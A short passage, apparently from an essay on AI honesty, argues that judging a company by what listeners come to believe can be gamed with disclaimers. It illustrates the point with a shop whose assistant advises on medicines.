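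A test based on what listeners come to believe can excuse a company as well as condemn it. If evaluators imagine a more cautious listener, they hold the company responsible for fewer false inferences, and the company can easily make listeners seem more cautious by adding a disclaimer. To limit this, evaluators should consider how the company encourages people to use the product and whether its warnings change what people believe. For example, a shop that wants customers to buy medicines on its assistant's advice should expect them to believe that advice.
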